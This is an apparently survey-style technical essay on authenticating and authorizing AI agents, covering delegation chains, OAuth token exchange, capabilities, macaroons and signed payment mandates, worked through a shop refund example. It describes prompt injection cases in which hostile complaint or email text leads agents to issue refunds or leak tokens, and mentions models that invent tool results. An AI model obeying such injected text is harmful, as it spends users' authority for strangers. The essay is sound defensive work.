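The signature has to cover at least the name of the site the bot is visiting, so that one website can't reuse it at another. If the signature covers nothing else, somebody who intercepts it could attach it to a different request to the same site before it expires, unless the site records a one-time number from each signature and rejects repeats. This hardly matters for browsing a catalog, but for placing an order the operator should also sign the full URL and a hash of the order's contents.

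The shop also doesn't learn who the customer is, whether she asked for the purchase, or whether the bot is well behaved. Anyone can register a domain in a few minutes and publish a key there, so a signature from an unfamiliar domain mainly lets the shop recognize the same operator next time. To give some bots more access than others, the shop would need an allowed-actor list of domains, and somebody would have to decide which operators to include.

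### Fitting the parts together

Each of these sources covers a gap in another. For example, the refund agent can authenticate to the identity provider with its SPIFFE certificate instead of a stored password. The provider then issues a token for the refund gateway and ties it to the agent's key. This leaves no password to steal from a configuration file, gives the gateway a token in the format it already supports, and makes a copied token useless without the agent's key.

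AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), a proposal to the IETF, combines existing standards rather than inventing a new protocol. The agent gets an identifier and a short-lived credential, as in SPIFFE, proves its identity with that credential, and uses OAuth tokens to show what it may do. The proposal draws on the work of WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF group that is extending this kind of identity to programs that call one another across several systems. Otsuka and colleagues add that AIMS includes explicit rules for an agent's life cycle, as well as credentials that carry two identities, presumably the agent's and that of whoever it acts for.

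AIMS had little formal standing when Otsuka and colleagues assessed it in April 2026. It was an individual submission, a draft that anyone can submit without the IETF's endorsement and that expires after six months unless renewed. Its security sections were still unwritten, which is a large omission for an identity system because they would need to cover what happens when someone steals a key or an issuer makes a mistake. The shop could sensibly use AIMS as a checklist of parts, but it couldn't yet conclude much from a supplier's claim to "support AIMS".

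NIST has meanwhile published its own starting point. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organization MITRE, set out ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they cover both companies and consumers, and together they call for the following:

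- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and investigators can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the operator can revoke it.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record captures its actions, and the agent can't alter that record.

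The principle of separating permission from decision applies most directly to allowed-actor lists. An agent that has read a malicious email may try anything, so the permission check must give the same result regardless of the model's reasoning. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining four of the principles, including least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. A reliably identified agent with far too much access would meet only some of them.

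NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of these design goals. It plans to run demonstrations with commercial products, then publish a practice guide with example builds.

Specialists disagree about how much of this can come from existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents differ so much from people that their identity systems need to be designed from first principles, while NIST wants to build on what exists. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo said that more respondents to NIST's concept paper favored evolution than revolution.

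The evolutionary camp seems to have the better case on the narrow task of giving a gateway a trustworthy name for an agent. SPIFFE was designed for software from the start, so the comparison with human identity doesn't count against it, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves call authentication the most mature part of the field. Their objection is stronger on later questions, such as whether the agent will behave as its operator expects and how authority passes through a chain of agents.

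### aiAuthZ: a name for every message

SPIFFE can establish that a request came from `refund-agent`, but not whether Alice or Bob, who share that agent, made it, and only Alice may issue refunds. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026), published with code and tests, describes a gateway that addresses this by verifying the person behind each message.

The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent can't edit the policy or read the users' keys. An administrator enrolls Alice by giving her a secret key and a role, which can be owner, member, guest or system. When she writes to the agent, software on her side computes a shared-key authentication code, an HMAC, over five fields:

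- her user identifier, `alice`
- an identifier for the session, meaning this conversation
- a hash of her message about the kettle
- a *nonce*, which is a random value that she uses only once
- the time, 10:02:00

Her software writes the fields in a fixed order without spaces, so that the gateway computes its code over the same bytes. The gateway then checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the code matches, and that the nonce is new.

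The time limit and the nonce together protect against replays. If someone records Alice's message and resends it at 10:04, the time is still acceptable, but the gateway rejects the message because it has already received that nonce. If they wait until 10:20, the gateway rejects the message because the time is too old. The time limit also lets the gateway delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass, instead of storing every nonce forever.

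The first verified message ties the session to Alice. If Bob signs a message with his own key and sends it into her session, the gateway rejects it. He can start his own session, but the gateway identifies him as `bob` and applies his permissions.

The remaining step connects the tool call to the person. When the agent wants to issue the refund, its program sends the gateway the tool's name and arguments, along with identifiers for the session and the latest verified message. The gateway itself looks up the user rather than relying on the program to identify her. It then checks her role, the arguments (such as allowed recipients or web addresses) and a rate limit. A sentence such as "Chris approved this" has no effect, because it doesn't change whose key signed the message. If the agents in the two-week Discord test had used such a gateway, the outsider who renamed himself "Chris" would also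 have needed Chris's secret key.

Kodathala tested the design on attacks adapted from the same Discord study. The largest experiment ran 15 language models on eight scenarios, five times each. He counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. Price did not reliably predict refusals, since the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool.

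The gateway was bound to refuse every attack, because Kodathala fixed the caller as someone other than the owner and each attack needed a tool that the policy reserved for owners. He acknowledges this, and values the result because it was the same with every model. The experiment is good evidence that models differ widely in what they refuse, but it doesn't test whether the gateway can tell one caller from another.

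A smaller comparison comes closer to answering that question. It uses nine cases from the Discord study that an authorization check or a rate limit could address. The full design blocked all nine. A version that had rules about arguments but didn't verify the user blocked four, and a version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. In the five cases that the version without user verification missed, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as running commands. A policy that doesn't take into account who is asking has to allow that tool for everyone or no one.

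This is more a worked argument than a measurement. Kodathala wrote the gateway and both weaker versions, which imitate the policies of two published systems without running their code. None of the versions combined his rules with an ordinary sign-in at the start of each session, so the comparison supports verifying the user but doesn't show that signing every message is better than a normal login. In three of the nine cases, none of the six models he tried in a related experiment made the dangerous call.

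The protection also depends on how the shop installs it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The shop would have to disable them or block every route out of the agent's machine except the one to the gateway. If it runs several copies of the gateway, the copies need to share a record of used nonces, or an attacker could replay a message to a copy that hasn't seen it. The agent also must not be able to read Alice's key, or it could sign messages as her. Kodathala concedes that the codes wouldn't convince an outsider who distrusts the gateway's operator, because the gateway holds the same key.

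Verifying the user doesn't help when the agent follows malicious text while acting with that user's authority. Suppose Alice signs a message asking the agent to summarize the morning's complaints. One complaint contains "refund all my orders", so the agent calls the refund tool and includes the identifier of Alice's genuine message. The gateway confirms that Alice is the active user and may issue refunds. It has a hash of her message, but it doesn't compare the refund with what she asked for. Only limits on which orders can be refunded, the amount or the number of refunds can stop the call.

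Kodathala encountered the same situation in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, where the injected text and the real user count as the same principal. The two models he tested made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all seven because its policy allowed payments only to known recipients. He points out that any policy layer with the same list would have blocked them, with or without signatures. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which lowered each model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%.

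## Acting for someone else: delegation and permissions carried by tokens

Kodathala's gateway connects a tool call to one person and one agent, but an agent can pass the work on. Suppose Alice asks the refund agent for a refund, and the agent starts a sub-agent, `refund-helper`, to deal with the payment service. Alice has *delegated* to the agent, meaning she has let it use some of her authority, and the agent has delegated to the helper. The sequence from Alice to the helper is a *delegation chain*. Even if all three identities are genuine, the payment service needs a rule for which of them to look up in its allowed-actor list.

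### Four rules for one refund

Suppose the shop adds limits to its list. Alice may refund up to 50 euros. The agent and its helper run under a service account (an account for software), which may refund up to 5,000 euros because managers use the agent too. Alice asks for a 5,000-euro refund on a friend's order.

If the payment service checks only the last actor, it looks up the service account, finds the 5,000-euro limit and pays. This gives Alice a limit a hundred times her own without her stealing a key or lying about her name. A shop can end up with this rule by default if each service authenticates only its immediate caller.

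If the service checks only the originator, it blocks this refund because Alice's limit is 50 euros. But it doesn't check which agent sent the request. Alice may also have a calendar agent that the shop never meant to handle money. If that agent requests a 50-euro refund on her behalf, the service pays it.

The service could instead check every member of the chain. Let K₀ be the set of refunds that Alice may make, K₁ the agent's set and K₂ the helper's. The chain may make only the refunds that all three sets contain, which is their intersection:

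**K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂**

When permissions limit an amount, their intersection is the smallest limit, here min(50, 5,000, 5,000) = 50 euros. A chain that includes the calendar agent gets no permission.

The fourth rule treats the whole chain as a *compound principal* with its own entry in the policy. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, this principal is *refund-agent for alice*. The shop might give it a limit of 30 euros because the agent is easier to trick than Alice, or allow 200 euros if the agent always checks first that the item is back in the warehouse. Checking every member of the chain could never produce the 200-euro limit. The drawback is a longer policy, since twenty employees and five agents already make 100 pairs.

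The table shows the largest refund, in euros, that each rule allows:

| Chain, with each member's own limit | Last actor | Originator | Every member | Compound principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (50), refund agent (5,000) | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 30, if the entry says so |
| Alice (50), calendar agent (0) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0, unless somebody adds an entry |
| Manager (10,000), refund agent (5,000) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Whatever the entry says |

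Checking every member is probably the best default, with compound entries for the exceptions. But it requires trustworthy evidence for each name and works badly for groups. If Alice and Bob both instruct the agent in a shared chat channel, counting both as members would block all refunds, because Bob isn't allowed to make them. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve several people with different permissions.

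The 50-euro limit also applies to each refund separately, so Alice can still get 5,000 euros for her friend by asking for 50 euros a hundred times. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. To enforce a limit on the total, the payment service has to record how much each person has already refunded through all their agents.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

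The problem behind Alice's 5,000-euro refund is older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language in a SYSX file called STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

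The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had identified the compiler and applied its permissions correctly. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. The refund agent is in the same position when Alice chooses the order and the amount and the service account supplies the permission.

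Checking every member of the chain would have protected the billing records if the user had no permission to write to BILL. But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, unless every user could write to STAT, which needed protection too. The refund agent may well have a similar need. If it records each refund in a fraud log that Alice must not edit, it has to act for Alice when it issues the refund and for itself when it writes to the log.

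To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. Hardy says the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tallam claims that the intersection rule rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy can never do more than its caller. That is true for the 5,000-euro refund. For the fraud log, the system would need a second chain that starts with the agent, and the agent's program would have to pick the right chain for each step, which is close to switching hats.

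### When a stranger's text uses Alice's authority

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that a model should treat as information gets it to do something the user didn't ask for. An example is the complaint that got the agent to issue refunds when Alice had asked only for a summary.

Suppose the complaint asks for 30 euros on order 2207. Alice and the agent are who they claim to be, and 30 euros is within every limit in the first row of the table. All four rules allow the refund. The person who wrote the complaint isn't in the delegation chain, so checking more names in the chain can't reveal his influence.

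Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes an agent to use the user's authority. The comparison holds up well, because the compiler at Tymshare used its own permission to open a file that a user chose, much as the agent in the shop example uses Alice's permission to pay for an order that a stranger chose. The agent is harder to repair, though. The compiler took a file name from one known place, which a programmer could find, but any sentence the agent reads might affect any of its later actions.

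As a remedy, Surapani and colleagues suggest checking what authority the chain has together with whether the content behind the action was entitled to use that authority. The second check requires a record of which text influenced which tool call, and a language model doesn't naturally produce one.

CaMeL, a design that Tallam describes, avoids having to reconstruct that influence. It derives the program's steps from the user's own request, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. A plan for "summarize the complaints" would contain no refund. Tallam reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% without this protection. That seems an acceptable loss for a payment tool. The protection would be weaker if Alice asked the agent to "deal with the complaints", since the agent would then have to read them to decide which refunds to make.

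### A token that names two parties

The payment service can check more than the last actor only if it receives more than one name. OAuth, the framework behind MCP's optional authorization, has a standard way to send those names. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program trades one token for another that suits its next call.

In the shop, the exchange could work like this:

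1. The helper sends the shop's authorization server, which issues tokens, a *subject token* that identifies Alice as the person it is working for.
2. It can add an *actor token* that identifies the helper itself.
3. It can also name the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls the *scope*.
4. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and either refuses or issues a new token.

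The new token can express either *impersonation* or *delegation*. Under impersonation, it names only Alice, so the payment service can't distinguish the helper from her. Under delegation, it names Alice as the subject and identifies the helper as the actor in a field called `act`. If the helper sends no actor token, only impersonation is possible.

Alice's original token can also contain a field called `may_act`, which names a party that may act for her. The field is in effect an allowed-actor list inside the token, and the authorization server can check it before issuing a new token. The server should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise, anyone who has stolen one token may be able to exchange it for others.

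For a longer chain, the server can put one `act` field inside another. The outermost one names the current actor, and the earlier actors are further in:

```
sub: alice
act:
  sub: refund-helper
  act:
    sub: refund-agent
```

### Does the exchange flatten the chain?

The example above contains the whole chain through which authority passed, in a format that OAuth has had since January 2020. Tallam argues that OAuth's on-behalf-of tokens identify the originating user but don't natively represent this chain, which is wrong as a statement about what a token can contain.

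Under the standard, a service that makes an access decision must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. So if the payment service follows the standard, it can check Alice and the helper but must ignore the refund agent between them when deciding whether to allow access.

Leaving out a member can change the limit that applies. Suppose the shop gives the helper its own account with a limit of 5,000 euros, then cuts the refund agent's limit to 20 euros after a bad update. The payment service checks only Alice's limit of 50 euros and the helper's limit of 5,000, so it allows 50 euros, but it would allow only 20 if it also checked the refund agent's limit.

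The authorization server could prevent this by working out the 20-euro limit itself and writing it into the new token's scope, which is a top-level field. The standard allows this but doesn't require it. It only suggests using scope to limit abuse, and it lets the server decide whether to name the actor at all. Tallam is therefore right on the related point that nothing in the exchange itself guarantees a narrower token at each step, so the payment service has to trust the server's policy.

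Several proposals would make the chain more useful. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a path across several exchanges. They propose six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the path, which may suit a company that doesn't want to show its partners how its systems fit together. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would represent actors the same way in different types of token. Both are individual drafts, so a supplier could change or abandon support for them at any time. McGuinness also notes in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that unless each step comes with its own signed evidence, the receiver still relies on the latest issuer to have copied the earlier names faithfully.

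### Less authority at every step

*Attenuation* means that each delegation may narrow the authority it passes on and may never widen it. In Tallam's notation, if member i of the chain holds the set of permissions Kᵢ, then:

**Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ**

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on the left contains nothing outside the set on the right. Alice might have permission to refund up to 50 euros on any order, and let the agent refund only up to 40 euros on order 1182. The agent could pass that permission on to the helper that contacts the payment service. Its photo helper needs only permission to read the photo, which the agent must also have in order to pass it on. If a delegation would add a permission, the system in Tallam's design rejects it as malformed rather than just denying it.

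If every step obeys this rule, the last set in the chain is already the intersection of them all. One reason to compute the intersection anyway is that a permission can outlast the one it came from. Tallam forbids this, but defines a permission's lifetime as a duration. Suppose the agent receives a 30-minute permission at 10:00 and gives the helper a 30-minute permission at 10:20. The durations are equal, so the rule is met, yet the agent's permission ends at 10:30 and the helper's at 10:50. If every set in the chain is checked at the moment of use, and an expired set permits nothing, the helper is stopped at 10:30.

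Tallam reports that attenuation held in every trial of the design's core and that decisions took only microseconds. Tallam hasn't yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark, and argues for its guarantees but doesn't formally prove them.

Choosing the narrow set is the harder problem in practice. The refund agent may discover halfway through that it needs the delivery record as well as the photo, and if Alice hasn't granted access to it, the agent has to ask her. South warns that people who get many such requests start approving them by reflex, so they end up granting broad permissions while only appearing to be in control. Setting a budget for a whole task may work better than asking about each step, although it gives the agent more room to make a mistake.

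### Permission without a name

A more radical response is to replace name lookups with a *capability* system, in which a program may use something because it holds an unforgeable reference to it. The reference both identifies the thing and gives permission to use it.

Hardy proposed this kind of solution for the compiler. The compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. It would use each reference for its intended purpose, without file names. The user couldn't direct the output to BILL because he would have no reference to BILL to give.

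Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reject in *Capability Myths Demolished* the common view that lists and capabilities are merely the columns and rows of Lampson's access matrix. A list must refer to its subjects by name, which is awkward for short-lived programs such as the photo helper. With capabilities, the agent can give the helper a reference to the photo without anyone adding the helper to a list.

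Their other main objection is to *ambient authority*, authority that a program uses without selecting it. When the refund agent sends order 1182 to the payment service under its service account, all of the account's permissions apply automatically. With capabilities, the agent has to present the specific reference that allows this refund. Miller and colleagues argue that a deputy can't keep its authorities separate unless it can select which one to use.

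Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) goes further, arguing that access-control lists can't make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because messages lose information that the decision needs. One of its examples is a web attack called cross-site request forgery. Suppose Alice is signed in to the payment service and opens a stranger's web page. The page makes her browser send a refund request, the browser attaches her login, and the service treats the request as Alice's.

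"Can't" is fair for a list that receives only the sender's name. A token with the whole delegation chain restores some of the lost information, but it still doesn't record who chose the order number. Missing information of this kind caused the problem with both the compiler and the injected complaint. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks.

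The argument from practice is somewhat weaker than it was in 2003, when Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Systems such as SPIFFE now routinely issue identities to programs as they start, so a list can use those names, but it still needs a rule for names not already on it.

### A token that can only get weaker

*Macaroons* are a token format that brings capabilities to network requests. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove any. The format chains HMACs, the shared-key codes from the first section.

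Suppose the payment service has a secret key k and gives Alice's software grant 77, which allows refunds of up to 50 euros. The service computes a first code, t₀. Alice's software adds a caveat before it passes the grant to the agent, and the agent adds another for the helper:

- t₀ = HMAC(k, "grant 77: refunds up to 50 euros")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "order 1182 only")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "at most 40 euros")

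Each code is the key for the next. The helper receives the three pieces of text and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When it requests the refund, the payment service starts from k, repeats the three computations and compares its result with t₂. It then checks that the refund satisfies the grant and both caveats. To remove the 40-euro caveat, the helper would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. Adding "at most 5,000 euros" wouldn't allow a larger refund, because the earlier limits still apply.

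So Alice's 5,000-euro request fails here without anyone looking up her name or the agent's. The agent also didn't have to contact the payment service to create the helper's weaker token. South sees this as the main difference from token exchange, where narrowing a token always requires a call to a central server. The server adds delay, but it keeps policy in one place and makes tokens easier to revoke.

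The result depends on the agent using the right grant. If the service account still holds its own 5,000-euro grant, a carelessly written agent could try Alice's token, see it fail and then try its own. Miller and colleagues warn about this habit and compare it to trying every key on a ring until the door opens. The shop would do better to keep the large grant out of any session that Alice starts.

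A macaroon also lacks some of the protection that Miller and colleagues claim for capabilities. They distinguish *object capabilities*, which a program can pass only to others it already has access to, from capabilities that work like keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. An operating system can enforce the first kind because it carries every reference itself. A macaroon is a string of characters that a program can paste into an email, so it belongs with the keys in their classification. For keys, they accept two common complaints about capabilities, that the issuer can't confine them to certain holders and can't easily take them back.

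### Who used it, and how to stop them

Critics of allowed-actor lists tend to overlook two advantages. The log records who made each request, and the shop can revoke someone's access by deleting their entry from the list. If the payment service instead accepts any valid macaroon, its log might show that someone used grant 77 for order 1182, but not whether it was the agent, the helper or a thief.

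Object-capability systems can revoke access by using a *forwarder*, a small go-between that passes messages to a tool. Suppose the agent wants to give the helper access to the refund tool and be able to end it later. The agent creates a forwarder for the tool and gives the helper a reference only to the forwarder. To end the access, the agent tells the forwarder to stop passing messages. This also cuts off anyone the helper has shared the reference with. Miller and colleagues trace the method to 1974.

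With the forwarder alone, the tool can't identify the caller. The Horton protocol, which Miller later developed with two colleagues, makes this possible. When the agent introduces the helper to the refund tool, the protocol sets up a separate path for the helper instead of copying the agent's. The tool records the helper as responsible for whatever arrives on that path, and can close the path without closing the agent's. The tool uses identity to assign responsibility, but access still depends on the reference. If the helper relays requests for a stranger, the tool holds the helper responsible, which seems right.

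Horton shows that capabilities and attribution are compatible, but it reintroduces the need for identity. The tool must have a reliable way to confirm that the party on the new path is the helper, and every party has to use the protocol's go-betweens. A shop that sends plain macaroons to an outside payment company doesn't get the separate paths or the names that Horton provides.

Revocation is difficult with ordinary tokens as well. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling Alice's original token at 10:10 doesn't necessarily cancel the one the helper obtained from it at 10:05. Revocation can also lag in Tallam's model, because a delegation's validity depends on the permissions the delegator held when she made it. If the shop dismisses Alice at 10:10, her agent can keep working until the permission expires, unless something else stops it.

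South says revocation across such chains is largely unsolved, and that the problem is worst for tokens that holders can narrow without contacting the issuer. One partial remedy is the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that lets services tell one another about events such as a revoked account. Another is to limit how many times a token can be used, as well as how long it lasts. A grant that allows one refund of 40 euros can cost the shop at most 40 euros, however late the cancellation arrives, if the payment service counts uses across all copies of the token.

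In the kettle example, capabilities would remove the name lookup from the payment service. The service wouldn't have to decide which member of the chain to look up, and a false display name or a badly written pattern would no longer give access to the refund tool. But somebody still has to issue grant 77, after checking that the person asking for it is Alice and that she may refund 50 euros. If she moves to marketing, somebody has to stop issuing her new grants and cancel the old ones.

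The token also needs to be protected. If the agent's program puts it in the text that the model reads, instructions in a customer's email might cause the model to send it out. The program could keep the token itself and show the model only a label, such as "grant 77". Like any name, the label doesn't prove that the person using it has permission, so the program should accept only labels that belong to the current session. Otherwise Bob could ask the agent to use grant 77, and the program would attach Alice's token to his request.

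## Signed authorization records and what a valid signature proves

The payment service can use Grant 77 to decide whether to pay, but the grant is weak evidence for anyone else, such as an auditor or the customer's bank, because only the payment service holds the key needed to check the macaroon's codes. A *signed authorization record* is a statement, protected by a cryptographic key, that someone permitted or performed an action. If the signer uses a public-key pair, outsiders can check the record months later.

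### One refund as a signed record

Suppose the shop runs an approval service. It checks that Alice asked for the kettle refund and that the policy allows it, then signs a record. The agent sends this record to the payment service with its refund request.

| Field | In the kettle record | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `approvals.shop.example` | Who gives the permission |
| Principal | `refund-agent` for `alice` | Who may use it, and on whose behalf |
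| Action | `issue_refund` | Which operation |
| Resource | order 1182 | What the operation applies to |
| Hash of the arguments | `9c41...` | The exact amount, currency and card |
| Limit | 50 euros | The most Alice may refund at once |
| Validity period | 10:02 to 10:30 | When the permission works |
| Single-use number | `58207731` | Whether somebody has already used the record |
| Policy version | `refunds-14` | Which rules the issuer applied |
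| Key identifier | `shop-key-3` | Which public key to check the signature with |
| Signature | computed over all the other fields | Whether anyone has changed a field |

As with the codes in aiAuthZ, the hash works only if both sides write the arguments exactly the same way. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a standard for online purchases, therefore requires one fixed way of writing the data.

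The hash also ties the record to one exact refund. If the agent has to decide the amount later, the shop can omit the hash and rely on the limit, but this also gives a hijacked agent more freedom.

The payment service should check the record in this order:

1. Look up `shop-key-3` in its own table of trusted keys, and refuse the record if the key is missing or the shop has revoked it. The service must not use a public key that arrives with the record, because a forger could supply one.
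2. Verify the signature over the exact bytes of the other fields.
3. Confirm that the table ties this key to `approvals.shop.example`, and that this issuer may approve refunds.
4. Compare the validity period with its own clock.
5. Authenticate the sender and confirm that it is `refund-agent`.
6. Compare the action and order with the request, recompute the hash from the arguments it received, and check the amount against the limit.
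7. Confirm that it still accepts policy version `refunds-14`.
8. Look for the single-use number among those already used. If the number is new, store it and pay.

The service checks the number last so that a request that fails for another reason doesn't use it up. It has to look up and store the number in one indivisible operation, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass. It should also store the result with the number. If its reply gets lost and the agent tries again at 10:05, the service can then return the original result instead of paying twice.

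### What an attacker gains from a missing field

Suppose an attacker controls the refund agent but doesn't have the shop's signing key. The attacker can't create records, but can misuse genuine ones.

If the record has no hash of the arguments, the attacker can wait for Alice's 40-euro approval and then request 50 euros to a different card. The order number still matches, and 50 euros is within the limit.

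A record without a single-use number can be reused until it expires. One request a second from 10:02 to 10:30 makes 1,680 refunds, or 67,200 euros, unless the payment service blocks refunds above what the customer paid. If the shop uses two payment companies, each could pay once even with a single-use number, so the record would also need an audience field like the one in a token.

The validity period matters for approvals that nobody used. Suppose Alice cancels the refund at 10:05, before anyone uses her approval. Without an expiry time, the attacker could keep the record and use it next year, even if Alice no longer handles refunds.

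### Grants before the action, receipts after it

The kettle record is a *grant*, which the issuer signs before the action. It shows that the shop permitted a refund, but the agent may have crashed before using the grant. A *receipt* records the outcome afterwards, including a refusal or an error, but doesn't show that anyone had permission to request the refund. An investigator needs both records and a way to match them, such as a hash of the grant inside the receipt.

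For riskier actions, such as shutting down a server, He and Yu (2026) propose a more elaborate grant in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. The system first writes a structured case for the action, which includes the server's current state, the policy versions, the risk, and the widest permission the case could justify. Several independent evaluators then approve or reject the same case. One evaluator might apply the policy correctly but miss that the server is still handling traffic, which another could catch. If the evaluators approve the case, the system issues a short-lived permission no broader than the case allows, and it keeps the case, the votes and the result together.

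He and Yu's system still has to know who cast each vote, because each vote names its evaluator, although they present the design as a move away from trusting a caller's identity. They also assume that nobody has compromised the verification system.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses both grants and receipts. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the donation was announced on 28 April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, Google published version 0.2 alongside the transfer, adding support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

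AP2's grants are called *mandates*. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a *closed* one approves a particular purchase. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks her own shopping agent to buy another for up to 60 euros while she's at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable kettles and shops, and the payment mandate sets the 60-euro maximum. Both contain the agent's public key.
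2. A trusted screen shows the mandates to the customer, gets her consent and signs them. This screen must run ordinary code, not a language model.
3. The agent chooses a kettle for 55 euros, and the shop signs the final basket and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the basket that the shop signed.
5. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandates. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the price against the payment mandates.
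6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the closed mandate it answers.

With split mandates, the shop doesn't need to see the 60-euro maximum, which might tempt it to raise the price. The receipts and hashes make it hard for any party to swap in a different basket later.

The signature in step 2 may come from an agent provider instead of the customer. Verifiers can accept either the customer's own credential or a signature from a provider on a list they trust. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that when the provider signs, the "user" key is the provider's key, and its sample open mandate has the key identifier `agent-provider-key-1`. In a dispute, such a signature shows that the provider vouched for the customer's consent, but a dishonest provider could create the same record without asking her.

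AP2 also relies on the agent to prevent double spending. The agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule and approach two shops at once. A signature doesn't show how often a mandate has been used, so somebody has to keep count. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, notes in a draft framework that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a record shared by everyone involved. The draft, which was open for comments until 30 September 2026, proposes "Intent Services" to keep that record.

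### Why a shared key can't settle a dispute

Suppose the shop and the payment company share an HMAC key. The company refunds 400 euros and produces a request for that amount with a valid code. The shop produces a request for 40 euros, also with a valid code. An arbitrator who gets the key can verify both codes, but learns nothing about who is telling the truth, because either side could have made either record:

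**P(valid code | the shop made it) = P(valid code | the company made it) = 1**

Evidence that is equally likely under both stories gives no reason to prefer one. If the shop had signed its requests with a private key that the company never held, the company couldn't have made the 400-euro record without stealing the key or breaking the signature scheme. A valid signature on that record would show that somebody used the shop's key, but not that the shop's staff did.

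Shared keys still work well when the party checking the record only needs to convince itself, as in aiAuthZ. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a proposal by Abhinaba Basu in which the program that runs an agent issues HMAC receipts for tool calls, to catch a model that invents results. These receipts can help an operator check its own model, but they don't protect anyone from the operator.

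### Who signs, and who could forge

Public-key signatures move the dispute to the question of who could use the private key. The answer depends on which party signs.

| Signer | What it can observe | Whom the record might convince | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own requests and the replies | Its operator, if nobody has tampered with the agent | Anyone who controls the agent or its machine, including the operator |
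| Operator | Whatever its systems log | Its own staff, and customers who already trust it | The operator, or someone who breaks into its servers |
| Enforcement layer | Requests that pass through it, and its decisions | The operator, even if the agent is compromised | Whoever runs the layer, often the operator |
| Human | What the approval screen showed her | The shop and outsiders, as evidence of her approval | Anyone who can use her key, or a provider that signs for her |
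| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and its own response | The agent's owner, and others who distrust the operator | The service itself, or someone who steals its key |

Most of the receipt systems that Figuera surveys keep the signing key on the agent's or operator's side. The agent itself signs in the Agent Passport System, the agent's platform signs in Agent Receipts, and a separate program run by the operator signs in Pipelock. Moving the key out of the agent means that a malicious email can redirect the agent but can't make it forge the record of its actions, though this doesn't help a customer who suspects the operator.

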